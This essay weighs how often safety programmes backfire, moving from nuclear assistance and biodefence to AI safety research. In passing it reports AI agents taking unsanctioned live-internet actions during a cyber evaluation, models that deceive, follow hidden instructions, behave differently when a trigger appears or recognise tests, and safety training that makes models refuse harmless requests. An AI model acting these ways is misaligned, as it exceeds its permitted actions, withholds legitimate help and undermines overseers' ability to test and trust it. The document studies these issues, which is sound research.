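The makers of leaded petrol weren't trying to protect anyone from lead, but some programmes do aim to make a dangerous technology safer or put it to good use, and they may spread it in the process. Nuclear power assistance trains people who could later work on bombs. Vaccine research on a rare germ puts that germ in more laboratories. Security researchers publish software flaws so that companies will fix them, but criminals can read the reports too. Some people would also include AI safety research that advances AI capabilities.

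Nobody keeps a register of research programmes on dangerous technologies, as entomologists do for biological control agents, and people disagree about which programmes belong in the reference class. Civil nuclear assistance probably has the best records, which cover more than 2,000 agreements between countries and a short, much-studied list of weapons programmes.

### The bargain of Atoms for Peace

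According to McManus and Marshall's *United States Nuclear Export Controls*, the United States has shared civil nuclear technology since President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953. The programme offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear development if they accepted inspections and promised not to use the help for weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 later guaranteed its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

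American officials knew that exporting nuclear power technology could help other countries build weapons. Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a 1946 government report concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons needed the same industry. Power reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for bombs. A plant that enriches uranium to the 2% or 3% that reactors need can, with little more difficulty, enrich it to the 90% that weapons need. But officials also expected nuclear trade to give them influence. In 1957 the National Security Council predicted that American leadership in peaceful uses of nuclear energy would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

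Whether the programme could backfire in the strict sense depends on which aim we judge it by. If it was meant to provide electricity, any spread of weapons was a side effect. But if it was meant to slow the spread of weapons and led more countries to seek them, it backfired.

### Counting agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that peaceful nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they face security threats. He drew on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000. He found the effect even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists.

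Fuhrmann set out the method in his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), which preceded the article. He followed each country year by year, added up the agreements that entitled it to technology, materials or knowledge, and estimated how the total affected its chance of starting a weapons programme. A country dropped out of the data after starting one. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances and several other factors.

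In the dissertation, each additional agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme. Fuhrmann put its chance in 1978 at 88% above the 1968 level, which is 11% for each of the eight added agreements. Increases in this kind of model normally compound, which would make the rise about 130%.

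Fuhrmann argues that civil programmes build up skills and equipment until a weapon becomes a tempting next step. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, relied on a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor there in 1965. North Korea later built its own reactor and made plutonium for the bomb it tested in 2006. But cases like these can't show whether the countries would have got the bomb another way without the help.

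The second half of the dissertation also gives a reason for doubt. It finds that countries supplying nuclear help favour allies, countries that share an enemy with them, and countries already pursuing nuclear weapons. A country with a dangerous enemy has a reason to want the bomb and a better chance of receiving help, so countries that receive help could be more likely to seek the bomb even if the help had no effect. Controlling for rivalries and disputes reduces this problem but probably does not eliminate it.

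Dropping countries from the data once they start a weapons programme should exclude help that came afterwards, but researchers disagree about when programmes started. Fuhrmann used two lists of programmes. The first dates the start of Iran's to 1985, and the second has it begin in 1974, pause in 1978 and resume in 1984. An agreement Iran signed in 1977 therefore came before its weapons programme on the first list and during it on the second. The lists also differ on whether Libya, Romania, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia had programmes. Fuhrmann's main result held with both lists.

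In 2010 the same journal published responses by Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, and a contribution from Fuhrmann, under the title *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig had earlier found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" help, meaning weapons-grade material, help with bomb design, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. If only sensitive help matters, suppliers can withhold a few items and safely sell the rest. Fuhrmann denies that any assistance is "proliferation-proof". In his dissertation, the total number of agreements had a consistent effect on whether countries started weapons programmes, but sensitive help did not.

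### Counting reactors

Miller counted power reactors instead of agreements. His main data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The table gives his yearly rates of starting a weapons programme and the approximate number of starts they imply.

| Definition of a nuclear energy programme | Countries with a programme | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
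| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

Countries with nuclear energy were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme under the narrower definition, but more than twice as likely under the broader one. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level, though the second comes close (p = 0.10). Both sides of the public argument over nuclear power cite the paper. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled "Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists" In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* quotes the "more than twice" result against writers who say that Miller found the opposite.

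The higher figure rests on about four weapons programmes, including Iran's. Work on Iran's first power reactor began in 1975 but had stopped by the time its weapons programme started, during the war with Iraq. When Miller dropped Iran from a simple model, the estimated odds for countries with reactors fell from about 2.7 times those of other countries to about 2.1 times, and the p-value rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

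Miller then controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, since rich industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs. The odds ratio fell to 1.4. Nuclear energy was associated with fewer weapons programmes in seven of nine models with different definitions and controls, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power. At the rate for countries without reactors, 780 country-years would produce about 1.6 weapons programmes, and odds 40% higher would produce about 2.2. No analysis of these data could detect a difference of less than one programme in 47 years. Miller's results are therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence that the effect is zero.

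### Five countries on both sides

Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they put different countries in the exposed group. Between 1945 and 2003, at least 24 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts these countries as having received assistance, while Miller counts them as having no nuclear energy programme.

According to Miller, seven countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009 without having an energy programme at the time: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. All but China and Israel are among the 24. Iraq's weapons programme weakens the link between power reactors and weapons programmes, because Iraq had no power reactors, but it can strengthen the link between agreements and weapons programmes if Iraq signed the agreements before the programme began.

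Miller chose power reactors because governments were debating whether to let more countries build them. Countries such as Egypt and Turkey already had research reactors and cooperation agreements, so the question was what a power station would add. His comparison is therefore the better one for a decision about a power station, but it is less useful for judging Atoms for Peace as a whole, which also supplied research reactors and training. Fuhrmann is a better starting point for an official deciding whether to train foreign scientists.

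### Help compared with secrecy

A country that is refused nuclear help might give up on nuclear technology, or it might pursue it in secret. Miller explains his results by arguing that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors see more of what a country is doing, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

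His evidence includes 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing nuclear weapons. For countries with power reactors built or under construction, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of assessments and overestimated it in 48%. For the other countries, they underestimated it in 52% and overestimated it in 15%. The share they got right was about the same in both groups, so reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not more accurate.

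Iraq shows that relying on reactors as a warning sign could mislead. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that it could identify no weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on the country obtaining a foreign reactor. Instead, Iraq acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1990–91 Gulf War ended the effort.

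Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons, those with a power reactor built or under construction faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for the others. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions helped to stop some weapons programmes. Sweden designed its civil programme partly to provide plutonium for weapons, but came to depend on American technology and fuel that it could use only for peaceful purposes. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because the United States controlled the fuel for their power stations. Miller concedes that these were easy cases, since both countries were friendly with the United States. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes.

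If Miller's explanation is right, assistance may have prevented some weapons programmes and encouraged others. The net effect would then depend on how many countries would have built a bomb without help, which nobody can observe.

The number of backfires also depends on the harm threshold. Fifteen countries with energy programmes have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons. A count limited to finished bombs would record no harm in these countries, while one that considers how quickly a country could make a bomb might record 15 partial backfires.

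### Biodefence after 2001

The United States greatly expanded its biodefence research after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. The government paid for new high-security laboratories and work on vaccines, drugs and detectors. Critics feared that having more laboratories and trained staff would make an accident, a theft or a deliberate release by an insider more likely. They also feared that other governments would mistake the defensive work for a weapons programme and respond with their own.

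The 2001 anthrax letters gave some support to the fear of insider attacks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack counts against biodefence research as it was before 2001, but not against the expansion that began in response.

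Government auditors who reviewed the expansion found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking how many high-security laboratories the country had or for judging their combined risk. They expected the total risk to rise with the number of laboratories. Their criticism of oversight doesn't show how much harm the expansion had done.

The expansion's net effect is unknown because both its main benefit and its main danger concern rare events. The benefit of a vaccine against a deliberate release can be observed only if the release happens. A long period without a disaster doesn't prove that the laboratories are safe. If the expansion had created a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 25 years. Even with an 11% annual chance, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

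### Estimating a rate from five cases

Suppose a forecaster settles on a class of five such programmes and judges that one backfired. The plain share is 20%, but five cases are too few to treat that as the true rate. A standard correction assumes that, before seeing any cases, every possible rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. With k backfires in n cases, the estimate is then

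(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For one backfire in five, this gives 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. The table also shows how the estimate changes if the forecaster changes the verdict on a single programme.

| Backfires among five programmes | Plain share | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 4% to 64% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 12% to 78% |

Changing the verdict on one disputed programme therefore moves the estimate from 29% to either 14% or 43%. Civil nuclear assistance could easily be such a programme, since a forecaster persuaded by Fuhrmann might call it a backfire and one persuaded by Miller would not. Measuring a true rate of 20% to within 10 points either way would take about 60 programmes, and nobody has a list that long.

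Counting countries gives higher estimates. In Miller's data up to 2009, 33 countries began building or inherited a power reactor before starting any weapons programme, and five of them later started one. The same formula gives 17%, with an interval from 7% to 31%. Among the 25 countries that already had a reactor in operation, only Argentina later started a programme, which lowers the estimate to 7%. Scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

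These figures measure how often a weapons programme followed a reactor. They aren't backfire rates, because some of the countries might have sought weapons anyway. The 33 countries also bought from a few suppliers under similar rules, so for someone planning a programme in biodefence or any other technology, they are poor evidence, closer to one case than to 33.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A forecaster who thinks these programmes resemble medical treatments might give that belief the weight of 40 earlier cases with two backfires, a rate of 5%. Adding the five programmes, one of which backfired, brings the total to three backfires in 45 cases, or 7%, compared with 29% under the uniform prior. Both estimates use the same five programmes, so the difference comes entirely from the decision to treat medicine as a relevant class.

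## Kinds of AI safety work and the classes they resemble

AI safety work is anything people do to reduce harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse or systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of the field in a landscape report and identified 77 organisations. A single backfire rate would have to cover both a chatbot filter and an international treaty, so it makes sense to divide the work into kinds first.

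Training models to tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests, or adding safeguards around them, can backfire by making them behave worse in situations nobody checked. Testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour before users encounter it, but the behaviour may cause harm outside the test, or a clean result may reassure a company that should have delayed release. Research on understanding and controlling models may also help companies build more powerful ones. Governments regulate AI, and they or companies may pause its development, but either measure could give less careful developers the lead. Donors fund safety organisations that recruit staff and lobby politicians, but a campaign about the power of AI could persuade a government to race to develop it.

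| Kind of work | Class it most resembles | Shared feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and product safeguards | Changes to websites and apps | Developers compare many changed versions with the old one on fixed measures | A direct measure of the outcome, since benchmark scores only stand in for safety |
| Testing of models | Biodefence research | Staff handle a hazard in a closed setting to learn how to guard against it | A hazard that behaves the same inside and outside the laboratory, since a model may recognise a test |
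| Technical research that may advance capabilities | Civil nuclear assistance | The same knowledge serves safe and dangerous uses | A countable bad result, such as a weapons programme, and a list of agreements |
| Regulation and pauses | Precautionary regulation | Officials act on a suspected risk before anyone has proved it | Decades of later evidence on whether the risk was real |
| Grants, recruitment and advocacy | Charities and development aid | Donors pay organisations whose effects differ enormously | Trials with a comparison group |

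These matches are loose, and a different choice could change the rate a great deal. Training methods could also be grouped with new medical treatments, because developers often want to know whether a new method beats the one they already use. A forecaster who chose that class would start from a significant-harm rate of about 5% instead of Microsoft's rate of one third.

Some of these classes have no agreed backfire rate. Nobody has counted backfires in biodefence, Fuhrmann and Miller disagree about nuclear assistance, and the 88 false alarms in regulation were only alleged. Counts from within AI safety would be more useful, and most existing ones concern training methods.

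### 1,601 automated attempts

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways to correct ten alignment failures, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, whose Claude models served as the automated researchers. Anthropic's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

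Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. The best method for each failure also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,601 methods made the target failure worse, and their scoring rule makes this hard to work out. For each benchmark, they calculated

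share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A negative share means that training made the model worse. They then combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure into a geometric mean, which becomes zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third therefore scores zero. So does a method that changes nothing, and so does one that makes all three worse.

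The same problem affects the ideas from people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero. Like the product ideas at Microsoft, these ideas are a rare sample of what experts propose before anything is tested, but a score of zero doesn't show whether an idea was useless or harmful.

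### Partial counts of harm

The paper gives more detail on two week-long runs with larger models, of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, in which the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse on any of the ten or made it refuse significantly more harmless requests. They also checked general abilities such as arithmetic. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

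| Result, compared with the untrained model | 32-billion model (340 methods) | 72-billion model (227 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse on at least one of the ten behaviours | 0.6% | 0% |
| Worse by any amount at giving help with harmful acts | 40% | 22% |
| No improvement on at least one of the ten | 66% | 38% |
| Significantly more refusals of harmless requests | 20% | 37% |
| Rejected for any reason | 21% | 40% |

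For the 32-billion-parameter model, the significance count is 0.6%. The direction count, which includes every method that worsened the score on any of the ten behaviours, is between 40% and 66%, because 40% of methods made the model worse on help with harmful acts and 34% improved all ten behaviours. As in medicine, chance probably inflates the direction count, while the significance count misses small harms.

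The combined score in these runs can't record harm. It averages the gains on only the behaviours that improved, then multiplies that average by the fraction of the ten behaviours that improved. A method that closes 20% of the gap on five behaviours and slightly worsens the other five gets a score of 0.5 × 20 = 10. Only the separate check for significant harm could have rejected such a method.

Refusing harmless requests is strictly a side effect, since the aim was to reduce bad behaviour, but it came with the largest gains. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored 48, compared with 21.6 for the best method that passed every check, and it did better on nine of the ten behaviours. Someone who cared only about bad behaviour would choose the rejected method, but a company with customers to serve might say it had backfired.

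The percentages also depend on the baseline. All of them compare a method with the untrained model, so they should fall as the agents learn what works. If each method were instead compared with the best version so far, as at Bing, all 112 methods tried after the winner on the 72-billion-parameter model would count as failures.

### Harms that passed the checks

In the main study, instruction-following scores fell under the best method for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within its margin of error, so all ten methods passed the check. Chen and colleagues say that the check would miss any fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. As with the seven Scared Straight trials, the results are more convincing together than separately. If the methods had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,024, or somewhat higher because the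 ten comparisons share five untrained models. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but adds that they may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

In a few cases, training worsened the behaviour it was meant to improve. Chen and colleagues audited eight methods, four for deception and four for hidden instructions. They used Petri, a tool in which another AI model talks with the trained model and grades its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly improved results on every deception benchmark, but the model trained with it scored 8.1 in the audit, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5. That is one clear backfire in eight methods, though they chose the eight by rank, not at random.

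Training against a single benchmark was riskier. One team of agents had only one test of resistance to hidden instructions. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test and 2% on a second test the team had never seen. On a third, it did worse than the untrained model, scoring −12%. In a larger experiment on requests that try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, three teams each trained against a different benchmark. The winners' average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero, and scores rose on one benchmark and fell on two.

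Chen and colleagues also had a weaker Claude model correct an early version of a stronger one. In about 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while Anthropic's full production training closed 72%. The automated method improved the early version using far less training data than production training, but a company that used it instead of its normal training would have ended up with a slightly worse model.

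Chen and colleagues took all of these measurements soon after training. They did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, so the study does not show how often they are later reversed.

### Six safety methods side by side

*SafeRI* (2026) compares six ways to improve the safety of a model that handles images and text. One is the paper's own method, which intervenes only when it detects a risk. The table gives the change from the untreated model, which scored 86.56 for safety and 67.85 for general ability.

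| Method | Change in safety | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRI | +2.32 | −0.21 |
| Added safety layer that is always on | +2.85 | −7.41 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | +2.29 | −22.90 |
| SafeProbing | +1.51 | −10.62 |
| DTR | −0.42 | −1.74 |
| IMMUNE | −4.24 | −5.95 |

Two of the six methods lowered the safety score, so the backfire rate is 33% if every drop counts and 17% if only drops of more than a point count. All six lowered general ability, four of them by more than five points.

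With the uniform prior used above for research programmes, two backfires in only six cases give a 95% interval from 10% to 71%. The comparison also used a single model, and the comparison's designers had a reason to prefer results that made the rival methods look bad. A rival method might have done better if its inventors had tuned it for this model.

### Side effects that appear only in some settings

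Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing in harmless examples, training the model afterwards on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. All three lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour, but the treated models still misbehaved as broadly as untreated ones when a prompt resembled the original bad examples, a harm that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

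Suppose, with invented figures, that an untreated model misbehaves in 20% of conversations. After treatment, it misbehaves in 20% of conversations that contain a trigger, which are 1% of the total, and in no others. The overall rate has fallen from 20% to 0.2%, so the treatment worked. But a company that tests only conversations without the trigger will find no misbehaviour and may release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Users would then face a 0.2% rate instead of none, so the treatment would have backfired compared with no release.

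An intervention's effect can also depend on the language of the conversation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a single-author study, reports simulations in which an alignment intervention reduced harm by about 1.8 standard deviations in English and increased it by about 0.8 in Japanese. The English benefit also appeared in two other models, but the Japanese reversal did not, so the reversal seems specific to one model family. Like the aid programmes in Vivalt's data, an alignment intervention can help on average and still do harm in some settings, and a developer who tests only in English will miss harms that appear only in other languages.

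Side-effect rates are hard to estimate partly because researchers look for the side effects they expect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that compares a model before and after a change, on prompts from many sources, and reports differences in behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Such a wide search will turn up many chance differences, so the method limits the expected share of false findings. In tests, it detected changes that researchers had planted and found both intended and unexpected effects of real interventions. Applying it to a few hundred safety methods could give a much better estimate of the side-effect rate than any now available.

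*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a failure that no such count would capture. It argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe. This could be worse than a known failure, because developers who know they have failed can still stop. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, so their results provide little evidence about work without such benchmarks.

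### Incidents in testing

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cyber security evaluation.

The 8% is a rate of incidents per run, and it doesn't show how often testing does more harm than good. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm, so the share of runs that did known harm is 0%. The denominator is also doubtful, because all 122 runs belonged to one evaluation and a single weakness in its set-up could have led to all ten incidents. If the whole evaluation counts as one intervention, there is only one case, and it had an incident.

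A rate per run also leaves out the benefit, which depends on what developers and governments do with the results. Suppose that ten incidents each do 1 point of harm and that the evaluation has a 5% chance of preventing 1,000 points of harm after release. On average it does 10 points of harm and prevents 50, so it is worth running even though 8% of its runs go wrong. An evaluation with a 0% incident rate can also backfire if it misses a serious fault and its clean result leads a company to release a dangerous model.

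Here too, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the test, the same agents might have taken the same actions later, while working for customers with nobody watching closely. Estimating the backfire rate of testing would require a list of evaluations, the decisions that followed each one, and some idea of what people would have decided without the evaluation.

### Overlap with capabilities research

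The worry that safety research speeds up AI progress is harder to quantify. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. The paper proposes limiting the term "AI safety research" to goals that researchers can separate from general ability in the data.

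This finding is about benchmarks more than the effects of research. If a safety benchmark asks a model to spot false statements, a larger model will score better because it knows more facts, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. The correlation would be just as strong if safety researchers had never helped anyone build a more powerful model. The correlation is a reason to distrust some claims of progress on safety, but it doesn't show that safety work backfires.

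No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The newer experiments address the worry more directly by measuring how a safety method changes the abilities of the model that receives it. All six methods in the *SafeRI* comparison reduced general ability. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best methods maintained or improved college-level knowledge on eight of the ten failures and arithmetic on seven, but reduced instruction-following on all ten. On this evidence, safety training usually reduces some abilities.

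There are exceptions, and people disagree about whether they count as harm. On a smaller model, *SafeRI* raised both safety and general ability by 1.16 points. A product manager would welcome both changes. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count the gain in ability as a harm, and would regard the losses in the other experiments as harmless or even good. So the two could agree on every measurement and still report very different rates of side effects.

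These experiments also don't measure the main way safety research could speed up progress, which is through reuse by other people. Developers already use the same techniques, such as fine-tuning and training on human feedback, both to add abilities and to correct failures. Anthropic has released the software behind the automated researchers so that others can align their own models. Someone could probably replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming skill and have the agents improve models' scores on those instead.

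The study by Chen and colleagues therefore fits two rows of the table. It resembles a series of website tests because it is a source of training methods, and it resembles nuclear assistance because it is published research with other uses. Judging the second comparison would require following what other developers do with the software over several years, as Fuhrmann and Miller followed countries after those countries signed agreements or built reactors. Nobody has done this for safety research.

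### Assumed chances of doing harm

Without counts of how often AI safety work backfires, some people have assumed a rate. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that compares the value of projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations of values. In many of the simulations, a project meant to prevent extinction changes nothing, in some it prevents an extinction, and in others it causes one.

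The model's designers thought that any project able to reduce the risk from AI might also raise it, and they gave this a "nontrivial" chance by default. For a very large project on AI misalignment, the placeholder values were a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 30% chance that it was harmful.

With these values, 0.8% of all such projects would do harm (0.3 × 2.7%), compared with 30% of projects that had any effect. A critic could quote the 30% and a supporter the 0.8%, and both would be correct.

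The placeholders also set the size of a backfire at only 30% of a success. The project's average effect is then about 1.6% of that of a certain success (0.0189 − 0.3 × 0.0081). By the formula used above for aid projects, a 30% backfire rate cancels the gains only if the average backfire is about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as large as the average success. The assumption about size therefore matters as much as the backfire rate, and neither is based on a record of past projects.

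In the comments on the announcement, one of the model's developers wrote that users should take all the default assumptions lightly, because the team had concentrated on building a general tool. A reader asked why the large AI project was more likely to fail than a small one, since more money should raise both the chance of success and the chance of a backfire. The developer agreed with the reasoning and said they would probably update some of the templates.

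The results were unstable even with the defaults fixed. When the model allowed for a long future, the average value of extinction projects was positive in some sets of 150,000 simulations and negative in others, and it became stable only after billions of simulations. Rare futures with enormous populations dominated the average, so its sign depended on whether a few of them happened to include a rescue or a backfire. The developers also warned that the model treats its inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity could spread quickly through space, their expected value might be hugely negative.

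Few people have tried to make similar estimates for particular organisations. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 discussion named after a charity evaluator, mentions only one earlier effort, a set of models from 2021. It says this is because an estimator would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. It still recommends that people write their estimates down.

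## Whether AI safety work falls outside every class

Rethink Priorities had to assume how often AI safety projects backfire because nobody had counted. Some people go further and say that no count of past cases could supply the figure. They argue that past efforts lack the features that matter in AI safety work, that nobody has observed outcomes as distant as the ones it aims at, and that each side in a dispute can choose a reference class that suits it.

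### Whether past efforts are similar enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply the argument from novelty to a related question, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they rank predictions by how closely past cases resemble the new one. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's accident estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events, and harder still for extinction. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They conclude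 that extinction from AI has no reference class, though they call this "a matter of degree, not kind".

This argument applies only partly to safety work. AI has never caused an extinction, but safety methods backfire regularly, and Chen and colleagues' agents alone tried 1,601 of these methods. Past methods are a good reference class for predicting whether a new one will worsen a model's benchmark score. The argument still applies to whether the new method makes extinction more or less likely.

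Even then, a forecaster may know whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Someone with no idea how likely a house is to burn down can still be confident that storing petrol in the kitchen makes a fire more likely. Judging whether safety work helps or backfires only requires comparing the risk with and without it, and that comparison can be based on a good enough argument about how the work reduces risk.

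Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which amounts to saying that one kind of safety work usually backfires. By their own reasoning, they can't get this from a reference class, and they leave the argument for a later essay. A reader objects in the comments that the same uncertainty should keep them from being confident that restrictions would do harm.

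Another reader argues that AI safety work lacks a clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, and climate scientists can roughly separate normal emissions from the effect of efforts to cut them. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what AI development would look like without safety work. If a company would have invented the same safeguard six months later anyway, a researcher who publishes it has changed much less than a before-and-after test suggests.

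Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, says base rates work well when there are a dozen or so past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. A new way to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests probably passes this test. An international pause in AI development seems to fail it, but saccharin labels, swine flu vaccination and extra corn planting have so little in common that a pause might differ from each of them no more than they differ from each other. A very mixed class therefore makes the test easy to pass, but its backfire rate is little help in predicting whether any one member will backfire.

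### Outcomes nobody has observed

The follow-up of the Cambridge-Somerville boys, 72 years after their programme ended, is one of the longest in any of the classes above. People who work to prevent human extinction hope to affect the world for much longer than that, so even a base rate from ten-year results could miss the effects they care about most.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the general form of this worry, comparing acts by all their consequences, for all time. If someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child. Everything that child does, and all that follows, is then partly a consequence of helping the old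 lady.

The number of people affected grows with each generation, so we can't expect these effects to fade. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that we can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out either. If an act has n independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one point, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n.

Suppose the help itself is worth one point. With 100 side effects of one point each, the chance that the act does good overall is about 54%. With 10,000 side effects, it is about 50.4%. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

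If she is right, every class's backfire rate approaches 50% as the horizon grows, and the choice of class stops mattering. This applies to vaccines and drug courts as much as to AI safety. It also applies to doing nothing, since an official who declines to act changes the future too. A long horizon is therefore no special reason to avoid safety work.

Greaves also argues that we can still choose in ordinary cases. We have no more reason to expect the lady's delay to produce a tyrant than to prevent one. If both are equally likely, they cancel in the expected value, which is the average outcome weighted by probability. Only the foreseeable effects remain, and they favour helping. An act can therefore have a nearly 50% chance of making the world worse and still be clearly worth doing.

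This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle has a difficulty much like the reference class problem. Suppose someone will draw a book from a shelf, and we know only that each cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten separate colours. Greaves thinks people can often tell which division is natural, so the principle still works in simple cases.

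Safety research looks like a harder case. There are specific reasons to expect both good long-run effects, such as better control of powerful systems, and bad ones, such as faster progress towards those systems. These reasons don't mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is a real problem, especially for effective altruists. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

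A backfire rate from another field cannot settle a complex case, because the difficulty lies in weighing the reasons particular to that case. But many of those reasons concern events that people could observe within a few years, such as whether other developers use a safety technique to build stronger models. Observing these events would make the case less complex.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls the remaining objection "reference class tennis". According to *Inside outside view*, he was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who thought people should forecast the future from a class of similar cases instead of trying to visualise what will happen. In reference class tennis, each side responds with a class that gives the answer it wants, and neither can show that the other's class is wrong.

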